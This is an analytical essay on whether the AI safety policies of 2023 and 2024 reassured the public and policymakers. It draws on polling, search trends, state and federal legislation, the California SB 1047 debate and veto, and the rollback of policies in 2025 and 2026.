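Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. According to *Coupled-NeuralHP*, Pew's panel is the only nationally representative survey of attitudes to AI that has kept its wording stable. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in June 2025.

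Nearly all of that increase came before the policies. In Pew's summer 2023 survey, 46 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited. The two groups are about equal in size when they include independents who lean towards a party, so the national figure must have been around 52 percent. The drop to 50 percent in 2025 is hardly more than sampling error. Concern rose while attention was rising and stayed high after attention fell.

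The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 46 percent in 2023 to 51 percent in 2025, while the share of Republicans fell from 59 to 50 percent. If the policies had convinced many Americans that AI was under control, concern should have fallen somewhat, especially among Democrats, who had the most reason to trust Biden with the problem.

Two things weaken this evidence. By June 2025 Trump had been in office for five months and had revoked the order, so Democrats could have relaxed in 2024 and become worried again. Pew also asks about AI in daily life, which probably makes people think of customer service and schoolwork before they think of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues looked specifically at polls on loss of control and also report steady concern, with around 60 percent of people saying they were worried. But they mention some polls in which concern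 about AI's harms declined, so the picture for catastrophic risk is less clear than Pew's series suggests.

### Worry without attention

Concern can stay high while attention falls. Newspapers have limited space and readers have limited time, so more attention to one subject usually means less for another, but people can become more worried about one subject without worrying less about others. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which people who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about AI's immediate harms.

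People also search for a subject mostly when it is new to them, but they can worry about it for years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for eight weeks, 1,000 more people a week start worrying about AI. Each of them looks it up five times in the first week and never again, but stays worried. Searches would run at 5,000 a week and then drop to zero, even though nobody had been reassured. A poll taken a year later would still find all 8,000 people worried.

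Some people may avoid the subject because it worries them. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on psychological research in which reminders of death make people defensive, so that they play down or reject the message. They add that people find it hard to engage with a danger they have never experienced, and that most people badly underestimate exponential growth. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, those about extinction mobilised people less than any other theme, in all demographic groups. Downs similarly described people who find a problem threatening and suppress thoughts of it. Such people would still tell pollsters that AI worries them, but would skip articles about it.

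In YouGov's March 2024 survey, 44 percent expected AI to be bad for society, but only 30 percent expected it to be bad for their own lives, and about as many expected it to be good for them. This gap is another part of the answer, because people easily forget a problem that mainly affects others, even if they deplore it. Even the AI Policy Institute, which had an incentive to emphasize the issue, conceded in December 2023 that AI was less salient than other political topics.

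The steady concern is evidence mainly against symbolic reassurance. Of the four mechanisms, only that one requires people to feel safer, and there is little sign that Americans did. The steady concern also makes a reassuring policy less necessary to explain any lapse in attention, since attention to a worrying subject can lapse without such a policy.

### Other explanations for the decline

Several other things could have drawn attention away from catastrophic risk. The 2024 elections prompted many stories about deepfakes and misinformation, which took up news coverage even though Air Street Press considered them overblown. Axios pointed to disappointment with the technology. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, suggests that people got used to AI as they started using it for work, school and children's birthday parties,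 and moved on. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes an aggressive campaign to portray AI rules as pointless bureaucracy. Party politics may also have played a part once Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order. Arnold and Toner blamed a feud between people worried about extinction and people worried about AI's existing harms, though they were explaining why AI governance had stalled, not why the public had lost interest.

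| Explanation | When it could have started | What would distinguish it from perceived resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Election and deepfake stories | Late 2023, as the 2024 campaigns got going | Interest in catastrophic risk recovers after November 2024 without any change in policy. |
| Disappointment or familiarity with AI | Mid-2023, once many people had tried the chatbots | Interest falls most among regular users and returns when a much better model comes out, whatever governments are doing. |
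| Industry opposition | Mid-2023 in Europe, 2024 in California | Coverage of regulation grows and dwells on its costs. Under perceived resolution it would dwindle. |
| Party politics | Mid-2024, with the Republican platform | Interest drops mainly among supporters of one party. |
| The crisis at OpenAI | 17 November 2023 | Weekly data show a drop after Altman's return, and none in the two weeks after the order and the summit. |

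In most countries, only disappointment and familiarity could have started early enough to explain the public's loss of interest in 2023. But familiarity can hardly explain why Americans as a whole stopped looking up extinction in autumn 2023, because most had not got used to AI even by the following spring. In YouGov's March 2024 survey, just 23 percent used AI tools at least once a week and 36 percent never used them. Familiarity might explain the behaviour of journalists and software developers, who took up the tools sooner.

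People can become disappointed in AI without using it, by reading about its mistakes. But the American press had been writing about AI's failings long before the decline. Of the 208 articles from 2021 and 2022 that Vicsek and colleagues studied, 53 percent mentioned the technology's shortcomings, and disappointment was more common than hype. Such stories did not prevent the alarm of 2023, so disappointment could explain the decline only if there were many more of them afterwards or people took them more seriously.

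Industry opposition and party politics came too late to have started the decline among the public, but their timing fits the cooling among insiders. Both would tend to make regulation a more prominent subject, and it was one of the main topics on the technology sites up to July 2024. People don't usually fight over a problem they think somebody has dealt with. On the other hand, an argument about the cost of rules can take up time that the same people used to spend on the danger, and an article count with a single category for "regulation" would not show the difference.

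## Lawmaking and advocacy in 2024

State legislatures in the US passed more than twice as many AI laws in 2024 as in 2023, so Biden's order had not convinced them that AI in general was taken care of. Hardly any of those laws dealt with catastrophic risk, though. Among bills on that subject, California's SB 1047 came closest to becoming law, and several of its opponents argued that the federal government was already working on the problem. If a belief that AI risk was being handled affected policymakers, there should be evidence of it in the debate over this bill.

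### More bills, mostly about other things

According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, a yearly collection of AI statistics, US states passed 49 AI laws in 2023 and 131 in 2024. Other counts are lower. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from a firm that follows state legislation, gives 99 for 2024, and Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, cite 14 for 2023. Presumably the trackers define AI laws differently. The lobbying figures in the table come from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles the reports lobbyists have to file.

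| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws passed | 49 | 131 | Stanford HAI |
| State AI laws passed, narrower counts | 14 | 99 | Hatz and colleagues for 2023, MultiState for 2024 |
| State AI bills introduced | 191 | 634 | Hatz and colleagues for 2023, MultiState for 2024 |
| AI bills introduced in Congress | 181 | More than in 2023, but few passed | Hatz and colleagues for 2023, Stanford HAI for 2024 |
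| AI-related regulations from federal agencies | 25 | 59 | Stanford HAI |
| Organisations lobbying the federal government on AI | 458 | 648 | OpenSecrets |
| Mentions of AI in the legislatures of 75 countries | 1,557 | 1,889 | Stanford HAI |

Every measure went up, though the size of the increase means little where a row combines two trackers. None of the measures distinguishes between people who wanted stricter rules and people who wanted fewer. A company lobbying against a safety bill counts the same as a charity lobbying for one, and a minister who tells parliament that AI will create jobs counts the same as one who warns of disaster.

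The totals also don't show how much of this lawmaking dealt with catastrophic risk. From the New World, a newsletter that opposes restrictions on AI research, counted 648 state and federal AI bills by 17 June 2024 and found that a majority dealt at least partly with content, such as deepfakes. Colorado's new law, the most ambitious state AI law of the year, was about discrimination. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed 17 AI bills in 2024, on subjects such as deepfakes, data transparency and the labelling of AI-generated material. Stanford's count of state AI laws enacted per year rose by 82 in 2024, but no state enacted one mainly about catastrophic risk until California did in 2025.

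A survey of officials before and after the order would help to explain this, but the best one ended before the order was signed. Hatz and colleagues surveyed about 500 local elected officials in spring 2022 and about 500 in May and June 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 percent, and the share who expected AI's long-term effects to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent. These increases show how strongly the alarm of 2023 affected officials. A third round in 2024 could have shown whether the policies calmed them.

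### What SB 1047 would have done

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of the bill in September 2023, almost seven weeks before Biden signed his order, and introduced the full text in February 2024. Wiener borrowed from the order and evidently did not think it made the bill unnecessary.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) used the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but only for models whose training computation cost more than $100 million. It also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune such a model (train it further on new data). From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds.

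The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as comparably grave harms to public safety. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

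Developers would have had these main duties:

- Before training a model, they had to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure they could shut it down, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to explain how they would test the model and when they would shut it down, and they had to publish it with only necessary redactions.
- Before releasing the model, or using it for anything besides training and evaluation, they had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to add safeguards. They also had to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.
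- They could not release or use a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
- They had to report safety incidents to California's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

The bill's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models went well beyond Biden's order, which only required companies to report their test results. The bill also covered a company's internal use of its models, which the EU's definition of a general-purpose model may leave out.

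The attorney general could sue developers, but could seek penalties for breaking the main safety duties only if the violation caused harm or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30 percent after that, or $10 million and then $30 million for a model at the $100 million threshold. Courts could also award damages or order a company to stop. The bill protected employees who reported dangers and set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the state's detailed rules, but it did not require developers to have a licence.

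Wiener treated the federal measures as a foundation for his bill. Developers would have had to consider guidance from the US safety institute and NIST, and the bill would not have applied where federal law overrode it. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, addressed to one of the bill's critics in Congress, Wiener (2024) wrote that the bill addressed the same types of risk as Biden's order and required the safety tests that the largest companies had already promised to the White House and at the Seoul summit. This counts against the idea that weaker measures crowd out stronger ones, at least among the bill's supporters, because the federal measures and company promises had made a stronger bill easier to write.

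### The votes and the coalitions

The state senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024. Technology companies, investors and some researchers campaigned against it during the summer, and Wiener weakened it in August. The amendments removed a proposed state agency and the penalty of perjury for false statements, and required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance". The state assembly passed this version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the senate approved the changes the next day by 30 to 9.

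The number of senators voting against the bill rose from one to nine even though the bill had become milder. The campaign against the bill is a more likely reason than federal policy, which had barely changed in those three months while the campaign had grown a great deal.

Many of the people who had raised the alarm in 2023 supported the bill. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, co-sponsored it. Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also backed it. After the August amendments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain.

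Opponents of California's AI bill included Google, Meta, OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House of Representatives. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reported that Firefox maker Mozilla also opposed it. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, thought that developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, could be held liable for what others did with them. He still wanted AI regulation and thought California could lead on it.

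Poll results on the bill depended heavily on who wrote the question. The AI Policy Institute told Californians that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes caused by their models if they had not taken precautions. Support was about 59 percent in July, 65 percent in early August and 70 percent in late August. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told people that startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and found 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against. Many respondents had probably never heard of the bill before. The AI Policy Institute's polls at least show that, ten months after Biden's order, most Californians would still back a strict law when they heard a favourable description of it.

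### "Both moving on AI governance"

Only some of the arguments against the bill resembled the claim that AI risk was already being handled. NetChoice (2024), the trade association that had attacked Biden's order as red tape, told Newsom that the harms in the bill were "theoretical" and that nobody had yet used a foundation model to cause mass casualties. This was a different argument, since people who think a danger is imaginary have no reason to care whether the government is dealing with it.

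The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote that the bill's requirements were "premature, and would duplicate the federal efforts". The two complaints are hard to reconcile, since duplication implies that similar requirements already existed. But no federal rule imposed the bill's main requirements, which were that developers add safeguards, hire an auditor and hold back dangerous models. Two other trade groups, SIIA and CTA (2024), called cooperation with the US safety institute "a sensible way" to make the most advanced models safer. Companies could stop cooperating at any time, which may have been part of the appeal of this approach.

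OpenAI (2024) gave the fullest version of the argument in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, listed the Bletchley Declaration, a similar agreement among the G7 countries, the Seoul Declaration, the companies' voluntary commitments and Biden's order. He wrote that OpenAI was "encouraged by the progress" in Washington and that the federal government could best manage risks such as biological weapons. He also claimed that OpenAI had "signed on to" the executive order, which companies could not sign. They had signed the voluntary commitments three months before the order.

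OpenAI did not claim that the federal government had done enough. Kwon called for more federal policy and endorsed a bill in Congress that would have given the US safety institute a basis in law. OpenAI had already shown a preference for federal rules in May 2023, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended a licensing system to the US Senate. Wiener pointed out that such a system was more intrusive than anything in SB 1047. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), he also said that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of SB 1047.

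OpenAI may have sincerely preferred one national law to fifty state ones, as large companies often do. But Kwon's argument was also convenient, because Congress was unlikely to pass such a law soon, and opposing the state bill in the meantime would leave OpenAI free of binding rules.

Members of Congress had less to gain financially, so their letters are better evidence of what policymakers thought. Representative Zoe Lofgren, who had welcomed Biden's order, led eight California Democrats who wrote to Newsom on 15 August. According to Roll Call, they complained that the bill concentrated on extreme cases of misuse and on "hypothetical existential risks", and paid too little attention to harms such as deepfakes. They also thought methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy".

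Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the state assembly that AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge", so they did not think the federal government had solved the problem. They found some reassurance in federal work, noting that strong controls already covered many of the physical materials needed for weapons and that agencies and Congress were "contemplating additional rules". They concluded that California should defer to Congress on this subject. They had previously defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal interference, so they did not think states should always defer.

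Defending the bill, Wiener replied that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks". Writing for Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, Gandhi argued in *Setting the Record Straight* that if members of Congress thought the subject was theirs to regulate, they could pass a federal law that overrode California's.

Lofgren's position was probably sincere. The House science committee, on which Lofgren was the senior Democrat, had held fifteen hearings since 2019 in which AI risk was a major focus, and someone who has put that much work into a subject may well overestimate how much progress has been made. When Newsom vetoed the bill, Lofgren said that "Congress and the Administration are both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*,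 2024). That is close to perceived resolution, but Lofgren had not lost interest. The belief that the federal government was acting seems to have made Lofgren less willing to accept action by a state, though it was only one of several reasons for opposing the bill.

Representative Ro Khanna, who signed the same letter to Newsom, agreed "wholeheartedly that there is a need for legislation" in a statement reproduced in Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*. Khanna proposed to start with privacy, competition law and labels on AI-generated products. These measures would not stop a model from helping to make a weapon.

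### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024) objected mainly that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether their use was risky, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He mentioned the US safety institute's work on national security risks and the state's own studies of threats to its infrastructure, but only as examples of the evidence that should inform a law.

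In his message, Newsom rejected the idea that the matter was closed. He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve" and warned against waiting for a major catastrophe before acting. He also accepted that California might need its own law if Congress did nothing.

One of Governor Newsom's reasons for the veto was that the bill covered only the largest models and so "could give the public a false sense of security". The same objection applies to the thresholds in the AI Act and Biden's order. Newsom gave no evidence that such laws reassure people, and the argument would have been useful to a governor who wanted to please the technology industry. But his use of it shows that at least one senior politician had thought about the effect and expected voters to find it plausible.

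It is hard to say how much the existing federal policies contributed to the veto. They probably made it easier to defend, because Newsom could point to experts already at work, but they don't appear to have been the main reason for it. Without them, opponents could still have argued that the science was immature, that the bill would hurt open models and that companies would leave the state. Newsom noted in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, which was reason enough for caution.

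State legislators knew about the same policies and passed the bill anyway. Overriding the veto would have taken two thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 assembly members. The bill had originally passed the senate with enough votes to meet that threshold, but it fell six short in the assembly. The legislature let the override deadline pass in November.

After the veto, the members of Congress who had asked for it came under pressure to produce the federal law they preferred. Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) reported renewed calls for Congress to regulate AI. MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* described a letter in which Americans for Responsible Innovation asked these members to take up the parts of SB 1047 they had said they liked, such as whistleblower protections. Congress passed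 no such law before its term ended in January 2025.

### Congress and the British government

A bipartisan group of senators led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer published a roadmap for AI policy in May 2024. It called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI and left regulation to the Senate's committees. From the New World described the roadmap as a turn against restricting basic AI research and cited the economist Tyler Cowen, who responded by declaring the AI safety movement dead.

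The roadmap shows that Senate leaders had become more interested in promoting AI than in restricting it, but not that they considered the danger under control. They asked committees to work out when the government should require tests before a model's release, a question that Biden's order had left open. A month earlier, four senators led by Mitt Romney had proposed federal oversight of the most extreme AI risks. They turned the proposal into a bill in December, too late for Congress to act on it.

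The House task force on AI reported that same month. According to the Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* (2025), the task force proposed that existing agencies, such as the Food and Drug Administration, regulate AI in their own industries, and it implicitly ruled out a comprehensive AI law. This is another form of the argument that the problem is already being handled, in this case by agencies that mostly predated AI policy by decades. The task force could hardly have relied on Biden's order, because Donald Trump, by then president-elect, had promised to repeal it.

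The task force also doubted the danger. Techdirt quotes its advice that Congress should not place undue burdens on developers "in the absence of clear, demonstrable risk". That standard would rule out most laws against a catastrophe that has never happened, whatever the government had already done about it. The Stimson Center criticised a further weakness in the plan. Large general-purpose models pose risks across industries, so no single agency would be responsible for those risks.

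In Britain, the Labour government that took office in July 2024 saw the voluntary testing agreements reached with AI companies under Rishi Sunak as a starting point for legislation, much as Wiener saw Biden's order. It promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that legislation the following year would make the agreements legally binding and turn the safety institute into an independent body.

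Ministers then postponed the bill. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that they wanted to align with the new Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. A belief that AI risk was already being handled would have been a likelier explanation if ministers had argued that the institute's voluntary tests were working well enough.

### What the campaigners did

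Groups worried about catastrophic risk called for stricter measures after the executive order and the AI Act. The pause letter of March 2023 had called for a pause of six months, while *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 proposal, called for one of twenty years. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, campaigned for a strict licensing system, and the Future of Life Institute proposed tight rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who lists these proposals in Techdirt, considers them authoritarian. Even by her hostile account, the campaigners did not think governments were taking care of the problem.

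Some organisations moved further into politics. In January 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. It doubted that the research would succeed in time and thought the public had become more willing to listen. PauseAI, a protest group founded in 2023, held small demonstrations in several countries in May 2024, about a week before the Seoul summit.

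Money is harder to track. Weiss-Blatt estimates that donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had put $1.6 billion into work on existential risk from AI, and that hundreds of organisations were now involved. But the total covers many years and includes about $665 million from a single cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute in 2021, so it can't show whether donors gave more or less after the policies.

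No funder or safety group appears to have announced in 2024 that it was scaling back because governments had acted. But donors don't always give their reasons, and one who privately felt reassured could have just made fewer grants. That the campaign groups kept going is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their staff were the people least likely to feel reassured and their jobs depended on the problem remaining unsolved. People who had joined in during spring 2023 and had no organisation to keep them involved would have been more likely to lose interest.

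On the day of the veto, SB 1047's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, announced that supporters would continue working on AI safety legislation (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). Wiener introduced a new bill in January 2025.

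## What happened when the policies were withdrawn or delayed, 2025 to 2026

Between January 2025 and July 2026, governments revoked, renamed or delayed several of the AI policies of 2023 and 2024. If those policies had made people less worried about AI risk, withdrawing or delaying them should have made people more worried again. Prompt alarm after a withdrawal would therefore be good evidence that the policies had reassured people. But anyone who stopped following AI because the government seemed to be handling it would be among the last to hear of a withdrawal, so a lack of alarm would be only weak evidence that they hadn't.

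### What governments took back

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), which revoked 78 orders and memoranda. The AI order is 59th on the list, between orders on Covid vaccination rules for federal workers and on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. The document gives no specific reason for revoking it.

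Trump signed a separate order on AI three days later. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered American "dominance" in AI. It also gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan. By then, agencies had frozen their work on Biden's AI policies, according to Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted in Fortune (2025).

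Companies' duty to report large training runs and test results ended when Biden's order was revoked, and the Commerce Department never finished the permanent rule that would have replaced it. Most of what the government lost was information. The US safety institute survived. Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that the Commerce Department had set it up under its own older powers, though many people connected it with the order because the two were announced about a day apart.

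In February 2025 the third international AI summit, held in Paris, turned from safety to investment. Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. The same week, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes these changes as part of a wider retreat and notes that the G7 countries' statement on AI that summer did not contain the word "safety".

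The institutes changed less than their new names suggest. The British institute said it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, but it kept testing models and working on weapons and cyberattacks. The American institute was given the added task of guarding US companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation, but it also kept testing models for dangers to national security. For someone worried about catastrophe, most of the useful work continued, though the new names were less reassuring.

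Kraus attributes the retreat to Trump's influence, competition with China, industry pressure and AI's growing record of success. France had begun resisting rules for general-purpose models in 2023, before Trump's return, when it had a promising AI company to protect. None of these causes involves a belief that governments had already dealt with the risk.

### What the EU delayed and what it kept

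The European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act on 19 November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Parliament and the member states' ministers adopted the AI part in June 2026, according to Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for leasing companies. That part took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules on high-risk uses would have applied, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys.

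The delay happened partly because the European standards bodies, which were supposed to explain in detail how companies could comply, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard, published that month. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, called the changes more cosmetic than real and complained that the EU had only given itself more time.

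According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the Omnibus also added a ban to the Act, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

The duties most relevant to catastrophic risk kept their original timetable. Developers of new general-purpose models have had to meet them since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, the same summer the EU postponed its rules on job applications and loans. The rules for the most powerful models still lack detail. The Commission has not requested formal standards for these models and relies on the code of practice, which, according to European Parliament Research, does not give a developer the legal presumption that it has complied.

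This makes the European delay a poor test of the claim. The delay could have alarmed people who were worried about AI in hiring, but someone who had relied on the Act to prevent a catastrophe had more protection in August 2026 than a year earlier. Euronews (2025) explained the proposal using examples of software that analyses CVs, marks school exams or assesses loan applications, which would not have made readers think of extinction.

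### Who heard about it

The American revocation is a better test, if people knew of it. Navigator Research's *A Majority of Americans are Concerned*, a survey report from early 2025, shows how widely Americans had heard of Trump's other early actions. Seventy-nine percent had heard at least something about his pardons for the Capitol rioters, and around 70 percent had heard about the actions on gender, birthright citizenship and tariffs. Only about two in five had heard of an order making it harder for Medicare to negotiate lower drug prices. That apparently refers to another item on the same list of 78 revocations, seven places above the AI order.

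Drug prices affect far more households than the reporting of training runs does, so two in five is probably a generous estimate of how many people heard that the AI order was revoked. If 40 percent did hear, and the news made a tenth of them newly worried, national concern would rise by 4 points, which two ordinary polls could easily miss.

Journalists also had a bigger AI story that month. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of the revocation, and a week later the release caused record stock market losses for Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI. A count of AI articles from January would therefore mostly reflect coverage of DeepSeek.

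### What people searched for

Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the revocation of Biden's order, the Paris summit and the renaming of both institutes. Trippenbach and colleagues found that they rose only in late August 2025, after news reports of suicides linked to chatbots. The best-known case was Adam Raine's. He was a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI over his death.

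Trippenbach and colleagues explain this with two familiar findings from psychology. People judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, and they pay more attention to what could happen to them. Any parent can imagine losing a child, but hardly anyone can picture losing control of an AI system. Edelman's account of reassurance suggests another reason, which is that people are unlikely to miss a safeguard against a danger they never see.

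Another jump in searches that summer shows how easily such data can be misread. Google's figures for "AI safety" and "AI risk" rose sharply on 5 June 2025, stayed high for eight weeks, and on 2 August fell back to their earlier trend of steady growth. Nobody has satisfactorily explained why. The EU's consultation on high-risk AI is an unlikely cause, because it opened on 6 June, a day after the jump, and a request for comments from specialists would probably not keep public searches high for two months.

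A change in how Google collects or classifies searches, or some automated source of them, seems a likelier cause of the jump and fall in searches than a change in public interest. The dates do fit the idea that people worry less when safeguards are in place. The US government took the word "safety" out of its institute's name on 3 June, two days before the jump, and the EU's duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August, the day searches fell. But public interest doesn't disappear overnight, least of all because of a compliance date that most people had never heard of. If searches hadn't fallen so abruptly, the institute's new name might have seemed quite a convincing explanation for the jump.

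### What the polls recorded

YouGov (2025) comes closest to measuring opinion before and after the revocation. In YouGov's March 2024 poll, while Biden's order was in force, 44 percent of Americans expected AI to have negative effects on society. The share was 34 percent in December 2024, 40 percent in March 2025, 41 percent in April and 47 percent at the end of June. Worry seems to have fallen during 2024 and returned after Trump revoked the order, as the claim predicts. This is the best support for the claim in any of the polls.

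This is weak evidence. Pew's question about whether people are more concerned than excited shows no such dip in 2024, so YouGov's December figure may have been unusually low. The timing is also wrong for concern about extinction, which matters most here. MarketingProfs reports from YouGov's survey of late November and early December 2024 that 36 percent were concerned about AI ending the human race. The figure was 37 percent in March 2025, two months after the revocation, and reached 43 percent only in June. If losing the order had made people more afraid of extinction, the increase should have come in the first quarter.

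Pew found that in 2024, while Biden's executive order was still in force, 62 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026 the share was 67 percent, according to the Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The 2024 figure may matter more than the increase. Most people weren't confident that the government could handle AI even when it was visibly trying to, so the order had given them little reassurance to lose.

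The overall change was small because the two parties moved in opposite directions. Among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, the share with little or no confidence rose from 54 to 74 percent, while among Republicans it fell from 70 to 61. Democrats lost confidence after Trump took over AI policy, as perceived resolution would predict, but Republicans gained some even though their president had just removed the main federal rules. Both sides were apparently judging by who was in charge, the party shortcut that Atkinson and colleagues described.

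Voters in Fox News' polls were just as doubtful. In early 2026, 63 percent lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, a view that Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* calls largely consistent since 2023. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the same series as a growing belief that the government will fail, because the share with confidence fell from 39 to 36 percent. Fox's reading is better, since a three-point change is within the usual margin of error.

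Demand for regulation was high throughout. In April 2025, 69 percent of adults told Quinnipiac University (2026) that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and in March 2026, 74 percent did. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which interviewed mostly the same people twice in 2026, found 65 percent saying "too little" in February and March and 68 percent in June and July, a change that could be due to chance. The AI Policy Institute's figure just after Biden signed his order was 75 percent. If the order had satisfied much of the demand for regulation and its revocation had restored that demand, the 2025 and 2026 figures should be clearly higher than 75 percent, and none of them is.

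Comparing results from different pollsters like this is risky, however. In June 2026, The Center Square, a news service, reported that 45 percent of registered voters thought there was too little regulation of AI, 23 points below Annenberg's figure for about the same time. Part of the gap comes from people without an opinion, who made up about 19 percent of The Center Square's sample and 1 percent of Annenberg's. Excluding them from both polls still leaves a gap of about 14 points. Differences this large could hide a thermostatic response of five points, so only questions that one pollster has repeated are much use for detecting it.

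| Pollster | Answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | AI's effects on society will be negative | 34% (December 2024) | 47% (June 2025) |
| YouGov | Concerned about AI ending the human race | 37% (March 2025) | 43% (June 2025) |
| Pew Research Center | Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 62% (2024) | 67% (February 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) |
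| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Annenberg | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (February–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) |
| Annenberg | Opposed to new data centres in their area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |

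The largest shifts in opinion were about jobs, daily life and data centres. Each either came at least a year after Biden's executive order was revoked or built up gradually during that first year. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in about four months, while the same people's expectations of AI's overall effect on the country hardly changed.

### How lawmakers responded

Legislators noticed that the federal rules were gone. It became much harder to argue, as opponents of SB 1047 had in 2024, that Washington was already working on the problem. Opponents of state laws argued instead that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down in a race with China.

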